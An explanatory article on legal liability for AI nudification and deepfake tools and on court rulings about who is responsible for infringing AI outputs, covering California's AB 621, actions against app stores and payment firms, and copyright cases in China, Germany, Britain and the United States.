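In June 2026 more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school in Pennsylvania, along with several AI companies they could not name. Male students had allegedly used AI to make hundreds of sexual images of at least 59 girls, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. The families say the school did nothing while this happened.

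A victim can often work out who made such pictures, because they circulate among people she knows. The software is harder to identify because, according to the Los Angeles Times, images from these sites carry no mark linking them to the site that made them. Finding the model the app runs on takes a further step, as the Tennessee teenagers found.

Plaintiffs can sue unnamed companies and then use the court's power to demand records that identify those companies. A student's phone might show which app he installed, and his card statement might show whom he paid. If the students refuse to answer questions, as people did in the first ClothOff suit, the families may depend on records held by app stores and payment companies. The families usually have to name the companies before the legal time limit runs out.

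The school is an easier defendant because it has a known address and probably insurance. But the claim against it is about how it responded to its students, so even a complete victory would leave the app available to students at other schools.

### Which firms keep the sites running

Nudification sites use many of the same services as other small online businesses. Wired reported in July 2025 on an analysis of 85 nudification sites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and 54 had used Google's sign-in system, which lets visitors log in with their Google accounts.

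| Supplier | What a site loses if it withdraws | Protection under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Web host or content-delivery network | Its place online, until it moves to another host | Fairly strong, because it stores what others provide |
| App store | Downloads, search results and in-app payments, but not its website | Fairly strong for listing the app, weaker for taking payments |
| Payment processor | Card payments, though some customers may pay in cryptocurrency | Weak, because moving money is not publishing |
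| Sign-in service | A quick way to register customers | Uncertain |
| Site that hosts downloadable models | New models and updates, but not copies it already has | Fairly strong for storage |

Researchers have focused most on app stores. In 2026, two investigations by the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit research group, found around 100 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could digitally undress people, as reported in TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). The group estimated that the apps had brought in about $120 million in total and been downloaded roughly 480 million times. The stores also ran ads for such apps, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026).

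A later figure from the same group is more than 30 times higher. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the group found Apple and Google had made $3.9 billion from such apps. Sherman, who campaigns against these apps for the women's rights group UltraViolet, counts Grok among them. That probably explains much of the difference, and it makes the higher figure a poor measure of spending on nudification, since many people pay for Grok and never use it for that.

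Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found 420 face-swapping apps in the two stores and tested 155 of them. About 70% let a user put someone's face on a nude body without any technical safeguard, and none openly advertised this use. A store that searches only for words such as "undress" would therefore miss them.

There is less evidence on what happens when a supplier withdraws, and most of it comes from individual cases. ClothOff lost its place in both big app stores and on most social platforms but remained available on the web and through Telegram. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sharing deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025. Its closing notice said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that the site had lost data. These cases suggest that the effect of a withdrawal depends partly on whether the site can replace what it loses. MrDeepFakes also depended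 on a large stored collection of videos, whereas a site that generates pictures on request needs only a model and a new server.

Payment companies can change what a site allows without closing it. Civitai, a site for sharing modified image models, banned models and images of real people in May 2025, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. Its card processor still stopped serving it because, according to Civitai, the processor objected to AI-generated adult content in general, including lawful content.

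### What California's AB 621 requires

California's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, turned informal pressure on suppliers into a legal duty. It applies to suppliers of a "deepfake pornography service", defined as a website, app or other service whose "primary purpose" is to create sexual deepfakes.

Liability under California's older law required a person to both create a deepfake and disclose it, so the law was poorly suited to pictures that only one customer sees. AB 621 treats anyone who owns, operates or controls a deepfake pornography service as both creating and intentionally disclosing the material. It also presumes that the operator knew the person shown had not consented, unless the operator produces that person's express written consent. A notice on the site forbidding nonconsensual pictures is not a defence.

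Anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" this conduct is also liable. A plaintiff would normally have to prove that the supplier acted knowingly or recklessly, which is difficult when the supplier is a host with millions of customers. AB 621 makes the case easier to prove by presuming that a supplier is liable if two conditions are met.

First, the person shown in the deepfake or a public prosecutor must send the supplier enough evidence to show that it is helping to keep an unlawful service running. The evidence must name the deepfake service, describe in general terms what the supplier provides to it, and include the sender's contact details. If the supplier prominently displays a customer service email or other reporting channel, the sender must use it.

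Second, the supplier must fail to take "all necessary steps" to stop serving the site within 30 days. A court can extend that time for a police investigation.

A prosecutor can then seek $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 if the supplier acted with malice, without proving that anyone suffered harm. A victim who was harmed can sue for her losses or choose a fixed award of $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. She can also claim the defendant's gains, punitive damages and legal fees.

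The statute doesn't specify how to count a supplier's violations. Suppose a payment company processes 1,000 payments for a site after the 30 days have run out. The company owes $25 million if each payment is a violation, but $25,000 if serving the site is one continuing violation.

The woman in the earlier example could send such a notice only if she knows which app made the picture, because the notice must name the app. A prosecutor who has tested an app can send a notice without waiting for a victim, so the statute may be more useful to city attorneys than to victims.

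AB 621 does not apply to conduct that Section 230 protects, and it exempts internet service providers that merely carry traffic. A host or an app store will probably argue that Section 230 protects it because it only stores or lists what somebody else built. A payment company has a weaker argument for that protection. In litigation over casino-style apps, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 did not protect Apple and Google from claims about processing payments, though that ruling does not bind other judges.

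The statute also leaves unclear whether a site that hosts downloadable models is a supplier. An app that has already downloaded a model keeps working if the host deletes the original, so the host is arguably not enabling the app's "ongoing operation". An API provider clearly is, because the app stops working without the API.

### The letters to Apple and Google

In July 2026, Chiu sent letters telling Apple to remove eight apps from its app store and Google to remove five. He accused both companies of "aiding and abetting" illegal pornography by hosting the apps, processing their payments and taking a share. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply. He also wanted them to stop handling payments for the developers and to check regularly for replacement apps.

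According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026), the letters focus on payment systems rather than content moderation. That would be a sensible choice, because Section 230 is likely to help the companies least with claims about payments.

InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports that Chiu wrote in the letters that both companies had been on notice about the payments for almost a year. Chiu cited reports and letters that the Tech Transparency Project sent in January and April. Those warnings could help show that the companies knew about the apps, but they would not have started AB 621's 30-day period, because a research group is neither a public prosecutor nor a person shown in a picture. Chiu's letters could have started it if they contained enough evidence.

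Google said it had removed all five apps and had already suspended hundreds of others. Apple removed three, began closing their developers' accounts and told four other developers to fix their apps or face removal. Both companies acted quickly after the two letters, but they had approved the apps despite already having rules against them. There appear to be no reports that Chiu has sued either company since then.

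Chiu might have difficulty suing an app store under AB 621 because the 13 apps mainly advertised themselves as face-swappers. If their primary purpose is swapping faces in ordinary pictures, the law's presumptions don't apply. Chiu would then have to prove that someone created and publicly disclosed a particular deepfake, and that the store knowingly or recklessly helped. A picture that stayed on one user's phone might not be enough. He could argue that an app's primary purpose is what its customers mostly do with it, whatever its store page says, but he would need data on their use.

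In May 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) and 54 other organisations pressed for wider action by asking state attorneys general to sue Apple and Google. Attorneys general had earlier written to search and payment companies, asking them to commit voluntarily to limiting access to deepfake tools, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* describes.

### Removing a service without a hearing

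AB 621 doesn't require a judge to find that a site is unlawful before the 30 days run out, or require anyone to tell the site's operator about the notice. A supplier has to decide for itself whether the evidence is good enough, and it has a strong financial reason to be cautious.

Suppose a payment company earns $600 a year from a small business that makes AI adult images with the written consent of everyone shown, and then receives a notice about that business. One penalty would be $25,000, so dropping the customer makes financial sense if the company thinks there is more than a 2.4% chance of having to pay. Doing so could also save the cost of an investigation. A lawful business could therefore lose its income although nobody has proved anything against it. Civitai's experience suggests that payment companies may go further than the law requires, even without a notice.

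Free speech law offers some protection when officials pressure suppliers. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court ordered an Illinois sheriff to stop pressing Visa and Mastercard to cut off a classified ads website that carried some ads for sex. He had no legal power to punish the card companies and had used his office to threaten them. Chiu's position is stronger because AB 621 gives him a claim to enforce, but a letter about an app the statute doesn't cover would look more like the sheriff's. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that legal experts expected the city's litigation to prompt broader First Amendment challenges.

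The law's defenders can reply that only the person shown or a public prosecutor can start the 30-day period, and that an accusation without evidence doesn't start it. Amendments in September 2025 added conditions to the presumption, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The law's definition leaves out general image editors. A supplier that believes its customer is lawful can keep serving it and contest the claim in court, and a customer that loses its account can sue for breach of contract if its agreement allows. Suppliers could already drop customers under their own terms, usually without a hearing.

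The reply is strongest for a site that openly sells fake nudes of strangers, because its operator has little lawful business to lose and is unlikely to appear at a hearing. It is weaker for a face-swapping app or a site that shares models, where the supplier can't easily tell how much of the use is lawful. Requiring the supplier to forward the notice and wait a week for an answer would take up little of the 30 days and give a lawful business a chance to produce its consent forms.

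Prosecutors can also ask a judge for permission before acting against a site. In September 2026 Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized the domains of 12 sites selling deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people. He acted under a court order, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). Requiring an order gives site owners more protection than a supplier's private decision does, although judges often grant seizure orders before the owner can respond.

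The Manhattan sites were also easier targets than a private image generator. They had names such as Deepfake Porn and offered finished images of celebrities, so investigators could see the evidence without knowing who had requested the images. According to *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026), Bragg had charged nobody when he announced the seizures. He said he was interested in "the infrastructure of crime" and that the people hosting the content were an important place to start.

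## Copyright rulings on who makes an infringing output

Courts have ruled on more roles in the chain in copyright cases than in the abuse cases. They have decided copyright claims against a wrapper app, a platform that hosts users' models, a company that runs its own model, a party that released a model, and an end user. The injured party is usually a business that owns a cartoon character, a photo library or a catalogue of songs, but the defendants argue, much as xAI has, that the user makes the output and they only supply a tool.

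A person infringes copyright directly by doing something the law reserves to the owner, such as copying a work, adapting it or putting it online. An inexact copy can still infringe if it is substantially similar to the protected parts of the original. Someone who helps or encourages another person to infringe may be liable for contributory infringement.

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), by the computer scientists Katherine Lee and A. Feder Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, divides the generative AI supply chain into eight stages. They run from creating the original works, through data collection, training and fine-tuning, to deploying the model and generating an output. Choices made at one stage can change the legal position of people at other stages. For example, a developer that keeps a character out of its training data lowers the risk for every app built on its model.

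| Case | Defendant's role | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraman, Guangzhou (February 2024) | Website using another company's model | Direct infringement; 10,000 yuan | In effect |
| Ultraman, Hangzhou (September 2024) | Platform where users trained and shared models | Contributory infringement; 30,000 yuan | Upheld December 2024 |
| Medusa, Shanghai (November 2025) | A user, and the platform he used | User liable for 50,000 yuan; platform not liable | Upheld April 2026 |
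| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich (November 2025) | Company running its own model | Liable for lyrics in the model and in its outputs | Open to appeal when issued |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, London (November 2025) | Releaser | Weights not an infringing copy; limited trade mark infringement | Appeal heard November 2026, no judgment yet |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI*, California (August 2024) | Releaser, and companies using its model | Main copyright claims may proceed | Ruling on the complaint only |

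### A website that had not built its model

Guangzhou Nianguang Network Technology ran Tab, a website that offered chat and image generation. In December 2023 the holder of exclusive Chinese rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, found that the site generated a picture of him for anyone who typed his name.

Nianguang sent requests to another company's model through an interface, and argued that China's 2023 measures on generative AI therefore did not apply to it. The court disagreed because the measures count anyone who offers the service through such an interface as a provider, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *China’s First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*.

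The court held that Nianguang directly infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. It presumed the company had access to Ultraman because the series is famous and easy to stream in China. In an ordinary copying case, access matters because it shows the defendant could have copied the work. Here the model presumably learned what Ultraman looks like when someone else trained it, so Nianguang's access does little to explain the output. The presumption let the court treat a wrapper app as the copier without any evidence about the training.

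Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *China GenAI Litigation Update*, read this as something close to strict liability. The court found infringement from the pictures alone and considered fault only when it came to money. It then found that Nianguang had been careless in three ways:

- it had no system for complaints
- it did not warn users against infringing other people's rights
- it did not label its pictures as AI-generated

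These three duties come from parts of the measures other than Article 9, which the AlienChat trial court cited. None of them would have stopped the model from drawing Ultraman.

The order to stop required Nianguang to keep improving its filters until requests related to Ultraman no longer produced similar pictures. The company had blocked some keywords, but a user could still get the character by typing "Tiga", the name of one version of him, without the word "Ultraman", according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Awaken the warrior of light* (2024). The court refused to order the deletion of Ultraman pictures from the training data, because Nianguang had not trained anything. The model's developer was not a defendant, so other apps could presumably keep using the same model to draw the character.

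### A platform for users' own models

The Hangzhou case concerned a platform, run by Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, that offered general image models others had released openly and let users adapt them with LoRAs. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small file that adjusts a large model so that it reliably draws a particular subject or style.

China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) describes how users could generate Ultraman images on the platform. One user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted some settings, trained a LoRA and published it there. Other users could combine the LoRA with a base model and type a prompt, and the result would look like Ultraman nearly every time. The platform showed Ultraman pictures and LoRAs on its home page, under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

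The court found that the platform had not directly infringed, because users had supplied the pictures and decided what to generate and publish. It also held that the platform had no general duty to check uploads in advance. But it found the platform liable for contributory infringement, because the platform should have known what its users were doing and failed to take reasonable steps.

The court relied partly on how predictable the pictures were. A platform usually can't foresee what a user will generate, but a LoRA trained on one famous character produces consistent pictures of that character, and any other user can reuse it. Shuimu also sold memberships, rewarded users for publishing models, and stated in its user agreement that it would not review uploads.

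After the claimant sued, Shuimu blocked the Ultraman material and began reviewing content for infringement. The court took this as proof that Shuimu could have done so earlier. The evidence rule on later repairs, which St. Clair faces in her case over Grok, would make that argument harder for an American plaintiff.

The court rejected Shuimu's claim to the safe harbour for hosts, because that protection does not cover a host that should have known of an obvious infringement. The claimant had asked for 300,000 yuan and was awarded 30,000 (about $4,200). The claimant appealed, arguing that the platform had also competed unfairly. The appeal court rejected this argument in December 2024. According to Hogan Lovells, it now counted in Shuimu's favour the measures the company had taken after being sued.

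The two Ultraman rulings differ partly because the claims were different. The Guangzhou court ruled on copying and adapting the character, while the Hangzhou claimant relied on the right to make works available online. A platform can copy a work without making it available online, so the Hangzhou court never had to decide whether the platform or the user makes the copy when a user generates a picture and keeps it.

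The cases also differed in what the user supplied. In Guangzhou the user typed a name and the service supplied everything that made the picture infringing, while in Hangzhou a user uploaded the pictures of Ultraman to the platform. Ma and colleagues describe a consensus among Chinese courts that a platform does not infringe directly when users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the results. This consensus fits the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases but does not cover the wrapper app in Guangzhou, whose users uploaded nothing.

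### Why the Shanghai platform was not liable

The Shanghai case was about Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user surnamed Li trained two LoRAs on a platform using more than twenty screenshots of her, then published and sold the LoRAs. In November 2025, the Jinshan District People's Court found that Li had infringed copyright and ordered him to pay 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). This is the clearest of these rulings against an end user, although Li was also selling a product.

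The platform was not liable because it had warned users about infringement, set up complaint and review systems, removed Li's models promptly and updated its screening, according to a summary of *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. On appeal, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court added that the infringement was not obvious, because deciding whether a generated picture was too close to Medusa took some judgment.

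The business was much the same as Shuimu's, so the results differed because of how the platforms behaved and how famous the characters were. This gives platforms a sensible reason to act on complaints, but it gives the owner of an obscure character less protection than the owner of Ultraman. If a court applied the same reasoning to pictures of people, a platform would have to recognise a film star but could plead ignorance about a private individual.

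*给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (蔡 and 邱, 2026) reports that the appeal court also read the reproduction right narrowly, as a right over reproducing a work so that people can perceive it. The court reasoned that training a LoRA on the Medusa pictures was not an infringement by itself, because a LoRA holds a statistical compression of the pictures and can't necessarily reproduce them. The infringement came when someone used the LoRA and it produced a picture substantially similar to the originals.

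That would help anyone who releases a model in China, since the model might contain no infringing copy until a user generated one. But 蔡 and 邱 point out that the Chinese cases do not settle how a court would treat a developer that trained a base model on works it collected itself.

### China's new guidance on safe harbours

In September 2026 China's highest court issued its first guidance on AI disputes, allowing judges to apply the safe harbour rules to generative AI providers by analogy. A provider that promptly deletes content after a notice can avoid paying compensation. Si Yanli, an official at the court, said that providers can't review each result or foresee what users will type, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication*.

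The guidance is hard to reconcile with the Guangzhou ruling, which treated the pictures as the provider's own copies and awarded compensation even though the provider had received no earlier notice. Si also said that providers must take "necessary measures" under certain conditions. Unless courts interpret those measures to include a filter, a company could keep producing the same infringing character and delete each copy as the owner finds it.

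### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court heard a simpler version of the same dispute. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics when users asked for them. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the outputs, which they had produced with their prompts.

On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich rejected the argument that users were responsible for song lyrics in the outputs of OpenAI's models. The prompts were simple and did not contain the lyrics. OpenAI had chosen the training data and trained the models, and it was responsible for their design, including their tendency to memorise. The judges concluded that the models, not the users, determined what the outputs contained. Six months later, the same court treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own words.

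The court's reasoning depends on how little the users contributed. If someone pastes in three verses of a song and asks the chatbot to fix the punctuation, the lyrics in the answer come from the user, and the court's argument would not apply. A request for an image of Ultraman "in cartoon style" looks more like the simple prompts in the Munich case. The man in the earlier example falls in between, because he supplies the photograph but not the nude body.

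The judges also held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, because the words were fixed in the parameters well enough for a simple prompt to reproduce them. It did not matter that nobody could identify where in the file a verse was stored. On that view, a company infringes by keeping such a model on its servers in Germany, even if nobody has asked it for lyrics.

The judgment was not final when issued, and OpenAI said it disagreed. The EU's Court of Justice may give a more authoritative answer in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's chatbot, Gemini. One question is whether the provider makes the copy when a user's prompt refers to a news article and the chatbot's answer reproduces part of it. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges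 often follow such opinions but are not bound by them.

### Whether downloadable weights are a copy

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London declined to treat a model as a copy. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, but dropped several claims during the trial, including those about training and about infringing outputs. Getty had not shown that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The remaining case mainly concerned the model's weights, the trained parameters that users download.

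British copyright law forbids importing or dealing in an "article" that is an "infringing copy" if the defendant knows or has reason to believe that it is one. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so downloadable weights could qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must contain the work or have once contained it. Stable Diffusion's weights do not store Getty's photographs, so they were not an infringing copy, even if training them had involved copying photographs abroad.

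The two European rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA showed that the models could produce particular lyrics almost word for word. Popular lyrics are short and appear on many web pages, so they recur often in training data, while most photographs in a large dataset appear once or a few times. A model might therefore contain a copy of one work and not of another, although the courts also used different legal tests.

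Getty has appealed. Stability AI has asked the Court of Appeal to uphold the result on the additional ground that a model can't be an "article" at all, according to ITBear's *Getty诉Stability AI版权案二审焦点在模型权重* (2026). The court heard the case on 11 and 12 November 2026 and had not given judgment by 3 December.

The appeal matters most to those who release model weights. If Getty wins, supplying the weights in Britain could be unlawful whatever users do with them, and a company that only hosted the files might also be dealing in infringing copies. If Stability AI wins on its own point, a developer could train a model in a country with looser rules and release it in Britain without breaching this part of copyright law, even if the model had memorised some works.

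Getty won a small part of its case under trade mark law, because some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced images with its watermarks. Stability AI argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. The judge rejected this and placed the responsibility on the model's provider, which controls the training images. The Munich court held something similar about lyrics. The trade mark finding covers only particular examples from versions 1 and 2, since Getty did not prove that real users in Britain had obtained watermarked images from SDXL or version 1.6. Stability AI did not get permission to appeal against the finding.

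### DeviantArt's defence that it only used the model

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is a proposed class action by artists. One defendant, the art-sharing website DeviantArt, offered an image generator built on Stable Diffusion. DeviantArt argued that it had merely implemented a tool that Stability AI provided, and that holding it responsible would expose countless other users of the model to liability.

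In August 2024, Judge William Orrick refused to dismiss the artists' claim against DeviantArt. IPWatchdog reports that the artists alleged that copies or protected elements of their works remained in every version of Stable Diffusion, including the one DeviantArt used. If that is true, DeviantArt was using infringing copies regardless of who trained the model. The number of people who do the same thing is not a defence to infringement, even if DeviantArt's warning about countless other users is accurate.

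Orrick had to assume that the allegations were true, so his ruling gives little indication of what DeviantArt will have to pay, if anything. The allegations depend on the theory that the London judge later rejected after a trial and the Munich court accepted for lyrics.

The artists also accuse Stability AI of inducing others to infringe by distributing the model. They have quoted its former chief executive, who said the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. This can't be literally true, because Stable Diffusion's first version learned from roughly two billion images, which leaves about one byte for each. But a model can memorise a few images that recur often in its training data, and researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered about a hundred from Stable Diffusion in 2023. The former chief executive's claim is better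 evidence of what Stability AI wanted people to think the model could do than of what it could actually do.

### Volitional conduct in American law

American courts require "volitional conduct" for direct infringement, and this requirement could decide many AI cases. Despite its name, it is a test of causation. It roughly means that the defendant must have done the act that causes the copy, not just owned a machine that other people use. The defendant doesn't need to know or intend that the copy infringes.

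The requirement comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), where a judge declined to treat an internet provider as the copier of messages that its computers had copied automatically. A federal appeals court extended it in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), which concerned a cable company that let customers record programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. The court held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy, though the company owned the equipment and chose the channels.

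An AI company would like to be in the cable company's position. The user types "Ultraman" and presses a button, and the rest is automatic. But the cable customer chose a specific programme and the system recorded exactly that. Someone who types a character's name gets a picture that did not exist before and whose details the model determined. Justice Antonin Scalia drew a useful contrast in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), between a copy shop where customers bring their own originals and a video-on-demand service that chooses what to offer. (He was dissenting, and the majority held a television-streaming company directly liable although its subscribers decided what to watch.)

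An image editor that alters an uploaded picture resembles the copy shop, at least for the parts the user supplied. A generator that draws Ultraman from his name alone looks more like a video-on-demand service, since its developer chose its training data. No American appeals court appears to have applied the requirement to generative AI. If one does and follows Scalia's contrast, the results could resemble those in China, where the court treated the company as the copier when the company supplied the character and as a helper when a user did.

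A wrapper app would be hard to classify because its operator neither chose the training data nor typed the prompt. The operator may therefore have the best argument that somebody else made the picture, but that argument failed in a Guangzhou court.

### Cox v. Sony and suppliers who know about misuse

If the user is the direct infringer, the supplier's liability depends on the rules for contributory infringement, which the US Supreme Court narrowed on 25 March 2026 in a case against the internet provider Cox Communications. Record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers illegally sharing music, and they said Cox kept repeat infringers online for their fees while cutting off people who didn't pay, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). In 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion for infringement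 of more than 10,000 works.

An appeals court threw out the award but upheld the finding of contributory infringement. The Supreme Court then unanimously reversed that finding. A provider is liable for its users' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can show that intent by proving either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to infringement. Proving that the provider kept serving customers it knew to be infringers is not enough.

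Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but not with the two-part limit. She would have left room for other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

Suppose a film studio tells an API provider, with examples, that customers of one app keep generating the studio's characters, and the provider does nothing. Before *Cox*, the studio could have argued that the provider knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Now the studio would need evidence that the provider encouraged the copying or designed its service for it. In the 2026 article *Sony's failed war against Internet piracy may doom other copyright lawsuits*, a lawyer named Cariello expects AI companies to benefit from the ruling because language models have many uses that don't infringe copyright.

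He is probably right about contributory claims against general-purpose models. But a LoRA made only to draw Ultraman is closely tailored to infringement, and whoever trains and sells it could be liable under *Cox*. The platform that hosts it has a better defence. The Hangzhou court held Shuimu liable because it *should* have known about the infringement, and in the United States that would no longer be enough. Shuimu's home-page recommendations might be enough if a court saw them as encouraging users to copy the character.

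*Cox* also leaves two other grounds for liability in place. It does not change the rules on direct infringement, so it does not help a company that makes the picture itself. The Court also did not consider vicarious liability, which applies to a defendant that can control an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. Cox had already defeated that claim on appeal, because subscribers paid it the same fee whether they infringed or not. That defence would be harder for an API provider that can refuse each request and charges for each image.

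### Where the analogy with privacy and abuse breaks down

The person harmed by a fake nude often doesn't own the copyright in the photograph used to make it. If a friend took the photograph, the friend owns the copyright. CMS's *Anonymised individual v Anonymised applet developer* (2026) describes a Chinese case that shows how copyright can leave out the people in the pictures. A photographer sued the developer of a face-swapping applet for using his 13 videos as material for swapping faces. His claim concerned the right to put his videos online and did not depend on what happened to anyone's face.

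The woman would have a copyright claim if the photograph was a selfie. In the United States, the main advantage of this claim is that Section 230 would not block it. But she would normally have to register the photograph before suing. She could claim the fixed sums that make such suits worthwhile only if she had registered it before the infringement began or soon after first publishing it, and few people register their selfies. If she posted it on X, the company would also cite the licence in its terms.

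The fixed sums also measure the wrong thing. An American court awards them for each work infringed, normally between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Under copyright law, all the images that Jane Doe 4's stepfather allegedly made from a single photograph would count as infringing one work and lead to one award. The Chinese awards of a few thousand dollars make sense as a rough price for using a cartoon character without a licence, but a licence fee is unrelated to what a victim of sexual abuse has suffered.

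The rules on intent don't carry over either. Direct copyright infringers are liable even if they don't know they are infringing, and the law can be that strict because the usual penalty is money. Most CSAM crimes require knowledge because the penalty is prison. *Cox* interprets copyright law, so it does not decide what a supplier of nudification tools must know to be liable. Its reasoning may still have some influence, since the Supreme Court was similarly reluctant in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) to hold platforms liable for aiding terrorists who had used them like any other customer. But legislatures can choose another rule. Under California's AB 621, a supplier that ignores one adequate notice about a deepfake pornography service is presumed liable, whereas Cox won despite keeping its customers after 163,000 notices.

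Copyright law is also more lenient about images that people keep private. The Hangzhou court refused to order the platform to delete everything related to Ultraman, partly because users might still study or enjoy pictures they had stored there privately. Possessing CSAM, by contrast, is a crime even if no one else sees it, and a fake nude may cause harm as soon as the software makes it, whether or not it resembles an earlier picture. China's highest court separated likeness from copyright in its September guidance, which treats using AI to copy a person's likeness without consent as a violation of that person's own rights and requires no proof that anyone copied a work.
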